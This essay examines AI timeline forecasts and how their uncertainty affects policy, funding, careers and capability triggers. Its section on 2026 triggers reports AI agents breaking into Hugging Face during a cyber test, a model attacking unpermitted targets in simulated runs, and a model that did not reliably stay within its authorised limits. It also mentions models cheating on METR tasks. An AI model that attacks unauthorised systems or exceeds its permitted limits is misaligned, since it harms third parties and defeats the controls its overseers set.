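Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of around 2050, and later analyses using similar models with updated data gave central dates around 2030.

Forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In late 2025, Kokotajlo's median went from about 2027 to about 2030. More recently, thezvi reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's findings at Anthropic had persuaded many people to expect advanced AI sooner. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

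A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now, so a good forecast's revisions are hard to predict. Metaculus users repeatedly moved their forecasts earlier, which suggests that they were slow to take account of progress. This doesn't show that their current median is too late, because they may have since corrected the mistake or overcorrected.

Older predictions about AI have a poor record. In an analysis of 95 of them, cited by Sarma and colleagues, experts' forecasts could not be distinguished from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. Metaculus has a good record on questions that have closed, but most of those were about ordinary events in the near future.

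In METR's original trend, the longest horizon doubled every 196 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, so the trend implied about 3.6 hours a year later. By then, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and even the bottom of its interval was above the forecast. The trend would have reached 12 hours about 11 months after Opus 4.6 did, although METR also changed its tasks between the two releases.

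Recent forecasts of AI's effect on research were too low as well. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. METR's central estimate of the total speed-up at Anthropic is a factor of 2. If AI caused 80 per cent of that speed-up, its share would be a factor of about 1.8. The Forecasting Research Institute has also concluded from recent test results that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

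A forecast's score can depend on what one measures. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Thezvi thinks the research speed-up at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that the scenario overstates the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both could be right if AI greatly speeds up research by doing many short tasks well.

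### Which signals are the most reliable?

Sarma and colleagues rank the evidence that people use to judge when AGI will come.

| Robustness | Signal |
|---|---|
| High | Growth in training compute |
| High | Capital investment in AI |
| High | The general move towards earlier dates |
| Medium | Continued improvement of models with more compute and data, at the rate past results predict |
| Low | Specific predicted dates |
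| Low | Forecasts of economic effects |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date. Language models wrote most of the report's text, and researchers directed them, checked the citations and corrected errors, including references to papers that don't exist. The researchers found no sign that the models' mistakes favoured any particular conclusion, but acknowledged that different models might share blind spots.

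The high rating for the move towards earlier dates is the hardest to defend. Forecasters read each other's work and react to the same new AI models, so agreement between surveys, prediction sites and compute models is weaker evidence than if they were independent. Capital investment has a similar weakness, because some of the companies spending the most also predict that advanced AI will come soon. Growth in compute is easier to check and gives a fair idea of how large a training run developers will be able to afford in 2028, but it is much harder to predict how capable the resulting model will be.

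## Which decisions change if advanced AI comes sooner or later?

People who disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive can still agree that a government should hire staff who can test AI models for dangerous abilities. They are less likely to agree about a research institute that needs ten years to produce results. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish policies worth having on any timeline from those that make sense only on some.

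### Policies for any timeline

Some work is worth doing whether advanced AI comes sooner or later. Governments can build technical expertise, learn to evaluate AI systems, track how capable those systems are becoming, and set up forums for international coordination. AI companies can invest in safety research, and research funders can invest in better measurements and forecasting methods. None of this work depends on a particular kind of AI, so it should stay useful even if something else replaces today's technology.

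Other policies depend on when advanced AI will arrive. Officials who impose strict safety requirements in the near future are assuming that advanced AI is close, while those who wait to see what happens to jobs before helping workers are assuming that it isn't. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state these assumptions and revisit them as evidence comes in.

Some policies belong partly in both groups. A government can wait for signs of mass unemployment before it pays out more in benefits, but it may need years to pass the laws and expand retraining schemes. If AI replaced many office workers within a year, a government that started legislating that year would be too late to help them. A government therefore has to build the system early, even if it never needs it.

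Sarma and colleagues also say that support for research, computing infrastructure and training should continue whatever people believe about timelines, because stopping and restarting is expensive. That is a good reason to have such programmes, but it doesn't determine how large they should be. A government sure that advanced AI would come in 2029 would get more from people already trained than from doctoral students admitted in 2027.

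### Is it better to prepare too early?

Many people argue that governments should plan for advanced AI to arrive early because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. If it comes in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards. A government that prepared in the 2020s for AI that arrives in 2050 would only have paid early for experts and testing facilities that it could use anyway.

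Sarma and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of preparing early. Money spent on unlikely scenarios can't go to present problems. Badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, make open models harder to release, and deter research that nobody will know about. These harms are spread out and hard to see, so people may give them too little weight. People can also use the argument for early preparation to justify almost any amount of spending, because they can defend the next safety measure by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

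Suppose a set of measures costs 1 and would prevent a harm of 20 if advanced AI arrived within five years, but would be useless otherwise. Under the cost-loss model, the measures are worth having if the chance of arrival is above 5 per cent. Ord puts that chance at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo's forecast implies about 54 per cent (their definitions differ slightly), so both should support the measures. But if the measures also hold back useful research, and their full cost is 6, the threshold rises to 30 per cent and only Kokotajlo should support them. A better estimate of what the measures would cost could settle this disagreement without anyone changing their timeline.

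The same test limits how much preparation is worthwhile. The first team of model testers might prevent a harm of 20 at a cost of 1. If a tenth team costs the same but prevents a harm of only 2, it is worth hiring only if the chance of early arrival is above 50 per cent.

On security, Sarma and colleagues accept the argument for preparing early. They say policies on dangerous capabilities should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building testing facilities too soon is much less harmful than being caught unprepared. In other areas, they look for actions that work reasonably well on several timelines.

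### Does it matter whether the date is 2027 or 2030?

When Kokotajlo moved his median from about 2027 to about 2030, Sarma and colleagues called the difference "a distinction of limited operational consequence". They thought it more important that informed forecasts had moved decades closer in five years. They are right about the difference for a government with no plans, which should start planning immediately in either case.

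It is less convincing for anyone whose work takes one to three years. Under a forecast with a median of 2027, work finished at the end of that year has about an even chance of being too late. Under Kokotajlo's newer forecast, the chance is only about 10 per cent. Sarma and colleagues say that if AGI arrives within one to four years, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late.

The timing also matters for anyone trying to influence the American government, because a new president takes office in January 2029. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord uses Kokotajlo's forecast to calculate the chance that advanced AI arrives during each presidential term.

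| Presidential term | Chance that AI matches top human experts in it |
|---|---|
| The current one, to January 2029 | 28 per cent |
| 2029 to 2033 | 35 per cent |
| 2033 to 2037 | 13 per cent |
| Later, or never | 24 per cent |

Someone who knew advanced AI would arrive in 2027 would spend all their time on officials now in office, while someone who knew it would arrive in 2030 would also get to know the people likely to advise the next president. They only need to know whether it will arrive before or after the next presidential term begins in January 2029. Moving a forecast from 2028 to 2029 therefore matters a lot for this decision, while moving it from 2030 to 2032 makes no difference. In Kokotajlo's distribution, the next term is the most likely one for advanced AI to arrive in, but Ord points out that planning only for that term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

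Timelines also affect what kind of work to do. A public warning made in 2026 might influence decisions in 2027, but few people will remember it in 2035, whereas researchers trained in 2026 could still be working then. Technical research on today's models is most useful if the first very advanced systems resemble them.

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare three dates by which AI might do all the work of AI research and development. If this happens by the end of 2027, they expect one of today's leading American companies to get there first. By 2035, they think other companies could have overtaken today's leaders, with a substantial chance that China is ahead. By 2045, they think the United States and China are about equally likely to lead. The table draws on their comparison and on Ord's list of projects that take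 years to pay off.

| Choice | If it happens by about 2027 | If it happens in 2035 or 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Detailed plans that use existing techniques | Foundational work and new fields |
| People | Experts who can start today | School pupils, students and people changing careers |
| Politics | Officials already in office | Candidates for junior offices, who may rise |
| Countries | Mainly the United States | China as well |
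| Investments | Shares in today's leading AI companies | Fewer of those shares, since their prices may crash or rivals may overtake them |

Most of these choices would be the same whether advanced AI came in 2035 or 2045. A forecast that only ruled out the next five years would therefore be precise enough to settle many of the decisions in the table, even if it left decades of uncertainty.

### How the date changes a funder's spending

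Charitable funders who want to reduce the risks of AI have to decide how much money to spend now and how much to invest for later. Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a mathematical model of this choice in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*.

In the model, a single funder controls all the available money, about $4 billion at the start. Each year the funder spends some of it on safety research and some on gaining influence over how companies develop AI. Extra spending in any one year brings diminishing returns, and influence gets more expensive as other people compete for it. Unspent money grows by 20 per cent a year at first, and that rate falls to 8.5 per cent over ten years.

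Research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is when AGI arrives. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle. The model multiplies that chance in each year by the probability that AGI arrives then, adds up the results with a discount for later years, and looks for the spending schedule with the highest total. The table shows the average share of the funder's money that this schedule spends per year from 2022 to 2030. The published figures for the hard cases vary slightly, so the table gives ranges for two of them.

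| Median date for AGI | Making it safe is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25 per cent | 30 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 2040 | 18 per cent | 12 per cent | 6–8 per cent |
| 2050 | 15 per cent | 10 per cent | 5–9 per cent |

Funders were then spending at most 3 per cent a year, which is below every figure in the table. If they believed the model, they should have spent more whether they expected AGI in 2030 or 2050, and they could have started without a better forecast. A better forecast would have helped them decide whether to stop at 10 per cent or go on to 30.

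But the choice of model matters at least as much as the date. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a different spending model, in which the best rate is no more than 5 per cent a year even if AGI is expected soon. That is at most a fifth of Cook and Corlouer's rates for 2030. The model's author says it is wrong, though it may still be right in the ways that matter.

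### What a funder gains from changing timelines

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the first model to ask how much a funder would gain from a more accurate timeline. He took two forecasts, one with a median of 2027 and one from Metaculus with a median of 2039. A funder unsure which to believe gives each a weight and combines them.

| Weight on the early forecast | 25 per cent chance by | 50 per cent chance by | 75 per cent chance by |
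|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
| 75 per cent | 2025 | 2028 | 2034 |
| 50 per cent | 2026 | 2030 | 2041 |
| 25 per cent | 2027 | 2033 | 2051 |
| None | 2030 | 2039 | 2060 |

Cook first finds the best spending schedule for the funder's original weights. He then supposes that the funder thinks harder about timelines and settles on new weights, and finds the best schedule for those. Finally, he works out how likely each schedule is to make AGI go well, judging both by the new weights:

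gain = (chance of success with the new schedule ÷ chance of success with the old one) − 1

The gain can't be negative, because the new schedule is the best one for the new weights. It is also relative, so if the old schedule gave a 20 per cent chance of success, a gain of 40 per cent would raise it to 28 per cent.

A funder who switches from certainty in one forecast to certainty in the other gains 20 per cent in one direction and 35 per cent in the other. In another version, where people build up skills and organisations as well as money and choose when to use them, Cook found gains of 18 and 45 per cent. His article is inconsistent about which direction gains more. In the summary, he says the gain is larger when moving from the later forecast to the early one, but in the analysis he says the greatest gains go to people who are wrongly confident in the early forecast.

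Cook found little or no gain from changing the funder's weights by less than 10 percentage points. Even moving from 40 to 60 per cent made very little difference. As with the data-centre planner's order, small mistakes close to the best plan do little harm.

For many smooth problems, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. If that held here, a 10-point change in the weight on the early forecast would bring a hundredth of the full gain, or less than half a per cent. Changing the weight from 100 to 50 per cent, which moves the median from 2027 to 2030, would bring a quarter of the full gain, or about 5 to 11 per cent. On that rough estimate, the difference that Sarma and colleagues set aside is worth something to a funder, but far less than the difference between 2027 and 2039. Cook's results aren't quite so smooth, because in his main model a small increase in the weight on early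 AGI can sometimes move a lot of spending forward.

The percentages depend on numbers that Cook guessed. For example, he put the chance of AGI going well if it arrived immediately at 25, 10 or 4 per cent, depending on how hard the problem is. Cook says he is less confident in these results than in the earlier ones about spending. He also expects the gains to be smaller for a funder whose plan is meant to work in many situations.

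His early forecast now looks too early. It gave AGI a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2025. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, about 38 per cent of the forecast's probability will have been on dates that have passed, and the median of the rest will be about 2029, assuming the probability is spread evenly between the published dates. On this evidence alone, a funder who began with equal weights should lower the early forecast's weight to about 42 per cent. That 8-point drop is too small to matter in Cook's model, and signs that AI is improving faster would raise the weight again.

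The two forecasts have also moved closer together. The latest medians from Metaculus and from Kokotajlo, who suggested the idea for Cook's analysis, are about two years apart. Their definitions differ, but a funder would probably gain much less from choosing correctly between them than between 2027 and 2039. A funder could still gain a lot from choosing correctly between Kokotajlo's forecast and that of the expert panel whose median is 2050.

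### Is a five-year project still worth starting?

Ord hesitated to write a book about threats to humanity because he thought AGI might come too soon for the book to matter. He wrote *The Precipice* anyway and thinks it is one of the best things he has done. Afterwards he assumed it was too late to write another, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

A book takes about five years to have much effect, including the time to plan it, write it and find a publisher. Ord gives transformative AI (roughly, AI powerful enough to take over the world) about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. If its arrival would make the book useless, the book's expected value is 80 per cent of what it would otherwise be. The book is then better than a project that has its effect immediately if, ignoring that risk, it would be worth more than 1.25 times as much (1 ÷ 0.8).

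Kokotajlo's forecast gives a chance of about 54 per cent that AI will match top human experts by the end of 2031. On that forecast, a five-year project is worth starting only if its value is at least 2.2 times that of the immediate one. Ord's and Kokotajlo's forecasts lead to different choices only for projects worth between 1.25 and 2.2 times as much as the immediate one. For example, a project worth 1.6 times as much has an expected value of 1.28 times the immediate project's on Ord's forecast, but 0.74 times on Kokotajlo's.

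The range of disagreement widens for longer projects. The table gives the value a project needs, as a multiple of the value of an alternative that brings its benefits now. Some of the probabilities are estimates for dates between those Ord gives.

| Project pays off in | Chance it is too late (Ord) | Value it needs (Ord) | Chance it is too late (Kokotajlo) | Value it needs (Kokotajlo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
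| Early 2029 | 10 per cent | 1.1 times | 28 per cent | 1.4 times |
| Late 2031 | 20 per cent | 1.25 times | 54 per cent | 2.2 times |
| Early 2037 | 40 per cent | 1.7 times | 76 per cent | 4.2 times |

Timelines therefore matter most to people considering a new research field or a long career in government, and least to those choosing between projects of a year or two. Someone who thinks a ten-year project is worth five times the alternative should start it whichever forecast is right. Estimates of such a project's value could easily be wrong by a factor of five, so improving them might help more than improving the timeline.

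A project that pays off in 2031 would keep nearly half of its value for a person whose median is 2030, but that person might reject it by making the common mistake of treating the median as a deadline. People can also overvalue a project that finishes shortly before AI arrives. A book that starts to influence people in 2031 will have little time to do so if transformative AI comes in 2032. The calculation also treats every year of arrival as equally important, which many people dispute.

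### Should people concentrate on early arrival?

Ord thinks people working on AI safety should have some projects for an early arrival of advanced AI and some for a late one. He wants governments, universities and civil society to give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. But he suspects that people already working on AI safety have gone further and are betting on early arrival.

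He warns officials against choosing whichever plausible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. He also warns them against waiting until the date is clear, because by then they will have time for only the crudest responses.

Ord expects that if transformative AI comes late, the world will have changed so much that plans tailored to today's companies and politicians will be much less useful. He therefore recommends being more open to ideas that wouldn't work now. He also recommends avoiding claims that would discredit people worried about AI if nothing dramatic happened for ten years.

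Others think most people should concentrate on early arrival. *Timelines to what?*, an essay on how to use AI timelines, condenses Ryan Greenblatt's case for giving it extra weight to two arguments. If advanced AI comes soon, few people will have worked on the problem, so each person's contribution will count for more. Early arrival is also easier to plan for, because we probably know which companies will build the AI, what methods they will use and which politicians will be in charge.

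Work for an early arrival may also be useful if AI comes late. MacAskill and Taylor note that people who do this work now will form a research community that can later turn to other problems. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that switching from short-term to long-term plans is easier than the reverse, since a late arrival leaves time to change. He makes an exception for projects such as building a movement, which nobody can rush at the end.

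Delaney also shows how two people with the same timeline can reach opposite conclusions. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe may believe that most of the danger comes from an unusually early arrival, and should concentrate on that scenario. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely should concentrate on a late arrival if they see a chance of success only then. Cook and Corlouer's model gives some support to the second strategy, but only under particular conditions, for example if the chance of success is low now but would rise steeply after a few decades of preparation.

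On balance, Delaney suggests acting as if AI will arrive at the 30th percentile of one's forecast, which is earlier than the median. That is early 2029 on Kokotajlo's forecast and about 2033 on Ord's, so the rule doesn't remove the disagreement between them. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh the impact they could have at each possible date. He also thinks people should specialise. Someone who works at a leading AI company is well placed to help if AI comes soon, while a school pupil can do more if it comes late.

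MacAskill and Taylor object that the case for focusing on early arrival leaves out how good the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover. They multiply the reduction in takeover risk by the value of the future that follows. Each estimated that value separately, using rough guesses about dangers such as a few people seizing power.

| AI does all AI research by | Value of the future, Taylor | Value of the future, MacAskill |
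|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates differ by a factor of three to five, but the choice between dates depends only on the ratio of the 2035 future's value to the 2027 future's. Their ratios are much closer, at 1.29 for Taylor and 1.54 for MacAskill. If the two dates are equally likely and a researcher could lower the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case, preparing for 2027 would be better only if it lowered the risk by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's estimate, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. If the researcher thinks 2035 is twice as likely, these thresholds double to about 2.6 and 3.1 points.

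MacAskill and Taylor think experts who can start work immediately may meet the original condition and should concentrate on an early arrival. They think funders should plan for dates nearer 2035, because funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. They advise people trying to improve a future without a takeover to focus on 2045 or so, when they think a takeover is less likely. MacAskill and Taylor say they might have ranked the dates differently if they had made their estimates on another day, so their advice for each group is more useful than the numbers behind it.

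### Forecasting the decisions instead of the technology

*Timelines to what?* proposes forecasting when people will make the most important decisions about AI, instead of when AI will reach some level of ability. Some of those decisions may come years before AI can do all AI research, and others years after, when people decide how to use its abilities. In the essay's example, a person can start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree. After the degree, they would have 40 per cent more impact in each year until the end of 2036 than without it.

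If the person treats the end of 2033 as a deadline, the options have the same total impact, because seven years of work at normal impact equals five years at 1.4 times that impact.

The essay then uses rough figures that Greenblatt endorsed for when the important decisions will come. These put 15 per cent of the decisions' importance before 2029, 25 per cent from 2029 to 2032, 20 per cent from 2033 to 2036, and 40 per cent later. The last 40 per cent doesn't affect the choice, because the degree makes no difference by then. Starting work now scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. Taking the degree gives up the first 15 but multiplies the next 45 by 1.4, so it scores 63, which is slightly better.

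Finally, the essay accounts for one person being able to do more good if the important decisions come early. It counts the period before 2029 three times as heavily as the period from 2029 to 2036, and the period after 2036 a third as heavily. With these weights, starting work now scores 90 and the degree still scores 63, so the person should take the job.

The choice between the job and the degree depends heavily on the multiplier of three, which is a guess based on an internal survey in 2024 that asked a slightly different question. The essay says it could be completely wrong. The degree is better only if the multiplier is below 1.2. If the multiplier is three, the degree is better only if less than 6 per cent of the important decisions come before 2029, with the later shares unchanged. Two people who put that share at 10 and 25 per cent would both take the job. The person choosing therefore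 needs a precise estimate of the value of early work much more than one of when the decisions will come.

Forecasting when important decisions will be made is closer to what people planning a career need, but these forecasts are harder to check. Greenblatt's capability forecast gives AI a 50 per cent chance of doing all AI research and development by March 2031, and in 2031 people will be able to see whether it does. People will disagree about which decisions were important, so nobody will be able to tell whether 15 per cent of the important ones came before 2029.

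## What can be done when no forecast is exact enough?

Forecasters may still disagree about advanced AI when it arrives, so officials can't wait for them to agree. Officials can, however, choose approaches that depend less on the forecast, though each still needs some forecasting. They might look for a plan that works tolerably well in many futures, put off the expensive part of a plan until they know more, or promise to act when AI passes a particular test.

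### Choosing the plan with the smallest regret

Robust decision making is a way to test plans against many possible futures without estimating how likely each one is. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) describes it as a way to find strategies that may work across those futures, learn where they are vulnerable and compare the trade-offs between them. An analyst might simulate a utility's plan for new power plants in thousands of futures with different demand, fuel prices and construction delays, then look for what the bad results have in common. If the plan fails mainly when demand grows quickly and turbines arrive late, the utility can add a measure for that case, such as contracts with customers who agree to cut their electricity use, and test the new plan in the same way.

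Analysts often compare plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out in a given future than the best available plan for that future. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a study of climate policy, describes regret with the question "how much better could we have done?" Under the minimax regret rule, analysts choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

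Suppose a government has three plans for advanced AI. The table gives the total cost of each plan, including any harm it fails to prevent, with the regret in brackets. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | AI arrives in 2028 | AI arrives in 2035 | AI arrives in 2050 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 40 (0) | 30 (10) | 30 (25) | 25 |
| Build up in stages | 55 (15) | 20 (0) | 12 (7) | 15 |
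| Wait for evidence | 100 (60) | 35 (15) | 5 (0) | 60 |

The rule picks the staged plan, which is never more than 15 worse than the best choice. A government that cared only about the worst possible cost would impose strict rules now, because they never cost more than 40. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, finds that choosing by the worst case is often too conservative.

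Minimax regret doesn't require precise probabilities, but it does require good estimates of what happens in the most extreme futures, where the government has the least evidence. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, examined the rule because Great Britain was using it to decide how much electricity capacity to buy several years ahead. He proved that when the decision is a single quantity and costs rise ever faster on either side of the best amount, two extreme scenarios determine the answer. The table shows the same pattern. Deleting the 2035 column wouldn't change any plan's largest regret, but if the staged plan cost 70 instead of 55 in 2028, the government would choose strict rules.

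Zachary also found that adding an option nobody chooses can change which of the others comes out best. Suppose the government considers halting AI development, which would cost 20 if advanced AI is due in 2028 and 60 otherwise. The lowest possible cost in the 2028 case is now 20, so the staged plan's regret in that case rises to 35. The largest regret is still 25 for strict rules and is 55 for the halt, so the government switches from the staged plan to strict rules, even though it doesn't choose the halt.

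The rule ignores probabilities, so arrival in 2028 counts equally whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in two. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) calls the evidence for using the rule weak, partly for this reason. Analysts can leave out futures that seem too unlikely, but doing so requires a judgement about probability.

It often helps more to work out which probabilities would make each plan best. In the original table, if 2035 and 2050 are equally likely, strict rules have the lowest expected cost only when the chance of 2028 is above 48 per cent. If the chance of 2028 is 5 per cent, waiting is best only when the chance of 2050 is above 75 per cent. People who disagree a good deal about timelines could therefore still agree on the staged plan if they accept the table's costs.

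AI policymakers have hardly used the full method so far. RAND lists water, energy and coastal planning among its applications of robust decision making. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) does something similar on a small scale. It tests all of a university's existing rules that bear on AI against hypothetical systems that become more capable step by step, and records where and how the rules fail. The university can then see which rules to repair without forecasting when students will have such systems, but the test doesn't compare the cost of different repairs. Rich Girven describes another partial application, the Infinite Potential simulations, in which officials rehearse their response to an AI crisis. A rehearsal covers only a handful of futures, so it can expose a bad plan but can't show that a plan is robust.

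### Paying to keep a choice open

A company that makes an investment it can't undo gives up the chance to wait and see. Dixit and Pindyck (1995) introduced this idea to a wider audience in *The new option view of investment*, which treats the chance to invest as an option, like the right to buy a share later at a fixed price.

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

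If the company builds now, its expected income is worth $1,100 today, so it expects a profit of $300. If it waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price has gone up. The factory would then be worth $1,650 and bring a profit of $850. A one-in-two chance of that profit is worth $425 next year, or $386 today. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more than building now.

The table shows how the comparison changes when one number in the example changes.

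| Version of the example | Expected profit from building now | Expected profit from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $300 | $386 |
| Price moves by $90 up or down | $300 | $586 |
| Price moves by $10 up or down | $300 | $273 |
| Factory costs $600 | $500 | $477 |
| Factory's cost rises to $1,000 while the company waits | $300 | $295 |

Waiting is worth more when the price is less certain. The company should wait only if the price could move by more than about $33 in either direction. A forecast with a narrower range is precise enough for the company to build now, because even if the price fell, waiting wouldn't have saved enough to make up for a year without income.

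Pindyck calculates that waiting loses more than it saves if the factory costs less than $642, or if its cost would rise by about a quarter in the meantime. Such an increase is quite possible for anyone building power plants for AI, since the price of a new gas plant roughly tripled between 2022 and 2025. Waiting can also let a competitor enter first, and it doesn't help if the company will know no more next year than it does now.

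A company can sometimes pay to delay a decision without losing the opportunity. If the widget maker otherwise had to build now or never, it should be willing to pay up to $86 for the right to decide next year. Anthropic's right to leave its SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice is a similar option, and so is a regulator's power to approve a utility's plants in stages.

Governments have a harder version of this problem because both regulating and waiting can be difficult to reverse. A government that postpones a rule can still pass it later, but a company that publishes a model's weights in the meantime can't take them back. Strict rules can also outlast the reasons for them. Option value is therefore a reason to wait only when waiting leaves more choices open than acting does.

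### Replacing a date with a test

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma" when governments face it. Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt unnecessary or ineffective measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, AI may improve too quickly for them to be prepared when that evidence arrives.

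One response is to choose triggers in advance, meaning observable events that will prompt a review or an action. Some AI companies have used triggers in their safety policies by making if-then commitments, such as a promise to add security measures once a model can give serious help with a cyberattack. A person who expects models to have that ability in 2027 and one who expects it in 2040 can support the same commitment, because it requires little of the company until a model has the ability.

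But a trigger is useful only if the response can be ready in time. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revisit their plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. Suppose a government wants safeguards in place when AI can do a month of work (a time horizon of 167 hours), and the safeguards take a year to build. The government should start building when the horizon reaches 46 hours if the horizon doubles every 196 days, or about 10 hours if it doubles every 89 days. If the government plans for the slower rate and the faster one occurs, it will have only five and a half months to build the safeguards.

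The government no longer has to forecast a date, but it still has to forecast how fast AI will improve over the following year. It also needs a test that works at its chosen trigger level. METR's tests become unreliable above 16 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol falls on either side of a 46-hour trigger depending on how METR scores cheating. Officials would have had to argue about the scoring before deciding whether to act.

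The government can avoid some of this by preparing before the trigger is reached. It can draft the law, hire the inspectors and decide who has the power to act, leaving only the most expensive steps for later. This shortens the lead time, so a forecast covering the next three months might be enough. The government can also set the trigger lower than it thinks necessary, if it accepts some false alarms.

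Sarma and colleagues warn against triggers that set off automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that people can't specify the important thresholds well in advance, will dispute what it means when AI crosses one, and can't know what the right response will be. They recommend using triggers to prompt a reassessment instead of a predetermined response.

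This advice limits the harm from a mistaken trigger, but if a trigger leads only to a meeting, officials who have a reason to delay can still do nothing. A reasonable compromise would be to automate steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as extra testing or tighter security, and hold a review before anything more drastic.

### How triggers worked in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under the new policy it wouldn't pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

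A company that pauses can fall behind competitors that carry on, so it has the most reason to drop a promise to pause when the time comes to keep it. Anthropic's change to its policy is therefore evidence against relying on triggers that a company sets for itself and can rewrite. The change also makes the policy harder for outsiders to check, because they would need to know how far ahead Anthropic is, which depends on competitors' unreleased models.

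OpenAI kept more closely to its policy. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" cyber abilities needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" abilities also needs them during development. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra would be Critical, and it paused whatever internal work on the model didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Acting without proof is sensible when a test can't give a clear answer in time.

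On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. It restricted the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later it began releasing a more limited version. Crossing the threshold therefore restricted access to some abilities but didn't stop the release.

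Whether that was enough depends on how well the restrictions work. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets it had no permission to touch in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The result shows how much depends on the safeguards, but it doesn't show that they fail, since they were off during the test.

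Safeguards can also take longer to build than the time between capability thresholds. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber abilities in February 2026, and Astra was Critical less than seven months later. A company that had waited for the first threshold before starting a year's work on safeguards for the second would have been too late.

Some of the danger came from models using existing abilities in ways nobody asked for, which no ability threshold would have caught. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their cyber skills. OpenAI later paused some training for two weeks. It also shelved a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

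### Should unreliable probabilities guide policy?

Triggers and regret reduce the need for probabilities, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't use estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction at all. They think a government that restricts people's freedom has to be able to justify doing so to those who disagree, and that these forecasts can't provide that justification. They don't object to researchers making such forecasts or to companies using them.

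Forecasters usually estimate a risk from similar past events. A car insurer can use the records of similar drivers, and its estimate might change by 20 per cent depending on which records it chooses. No past event is similar enough to extinction from AI to be used this way. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects size to damage. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

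That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The table gives the results Narayanan and Kapoor report.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25 per cent | 3 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38 per cent | 1 per cent |

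They argue that a good track record wouldn't settle who is right, because it gives little information about skill at judging rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never goes below 1 per cent. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better one scored higher on a logarithmic scale, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

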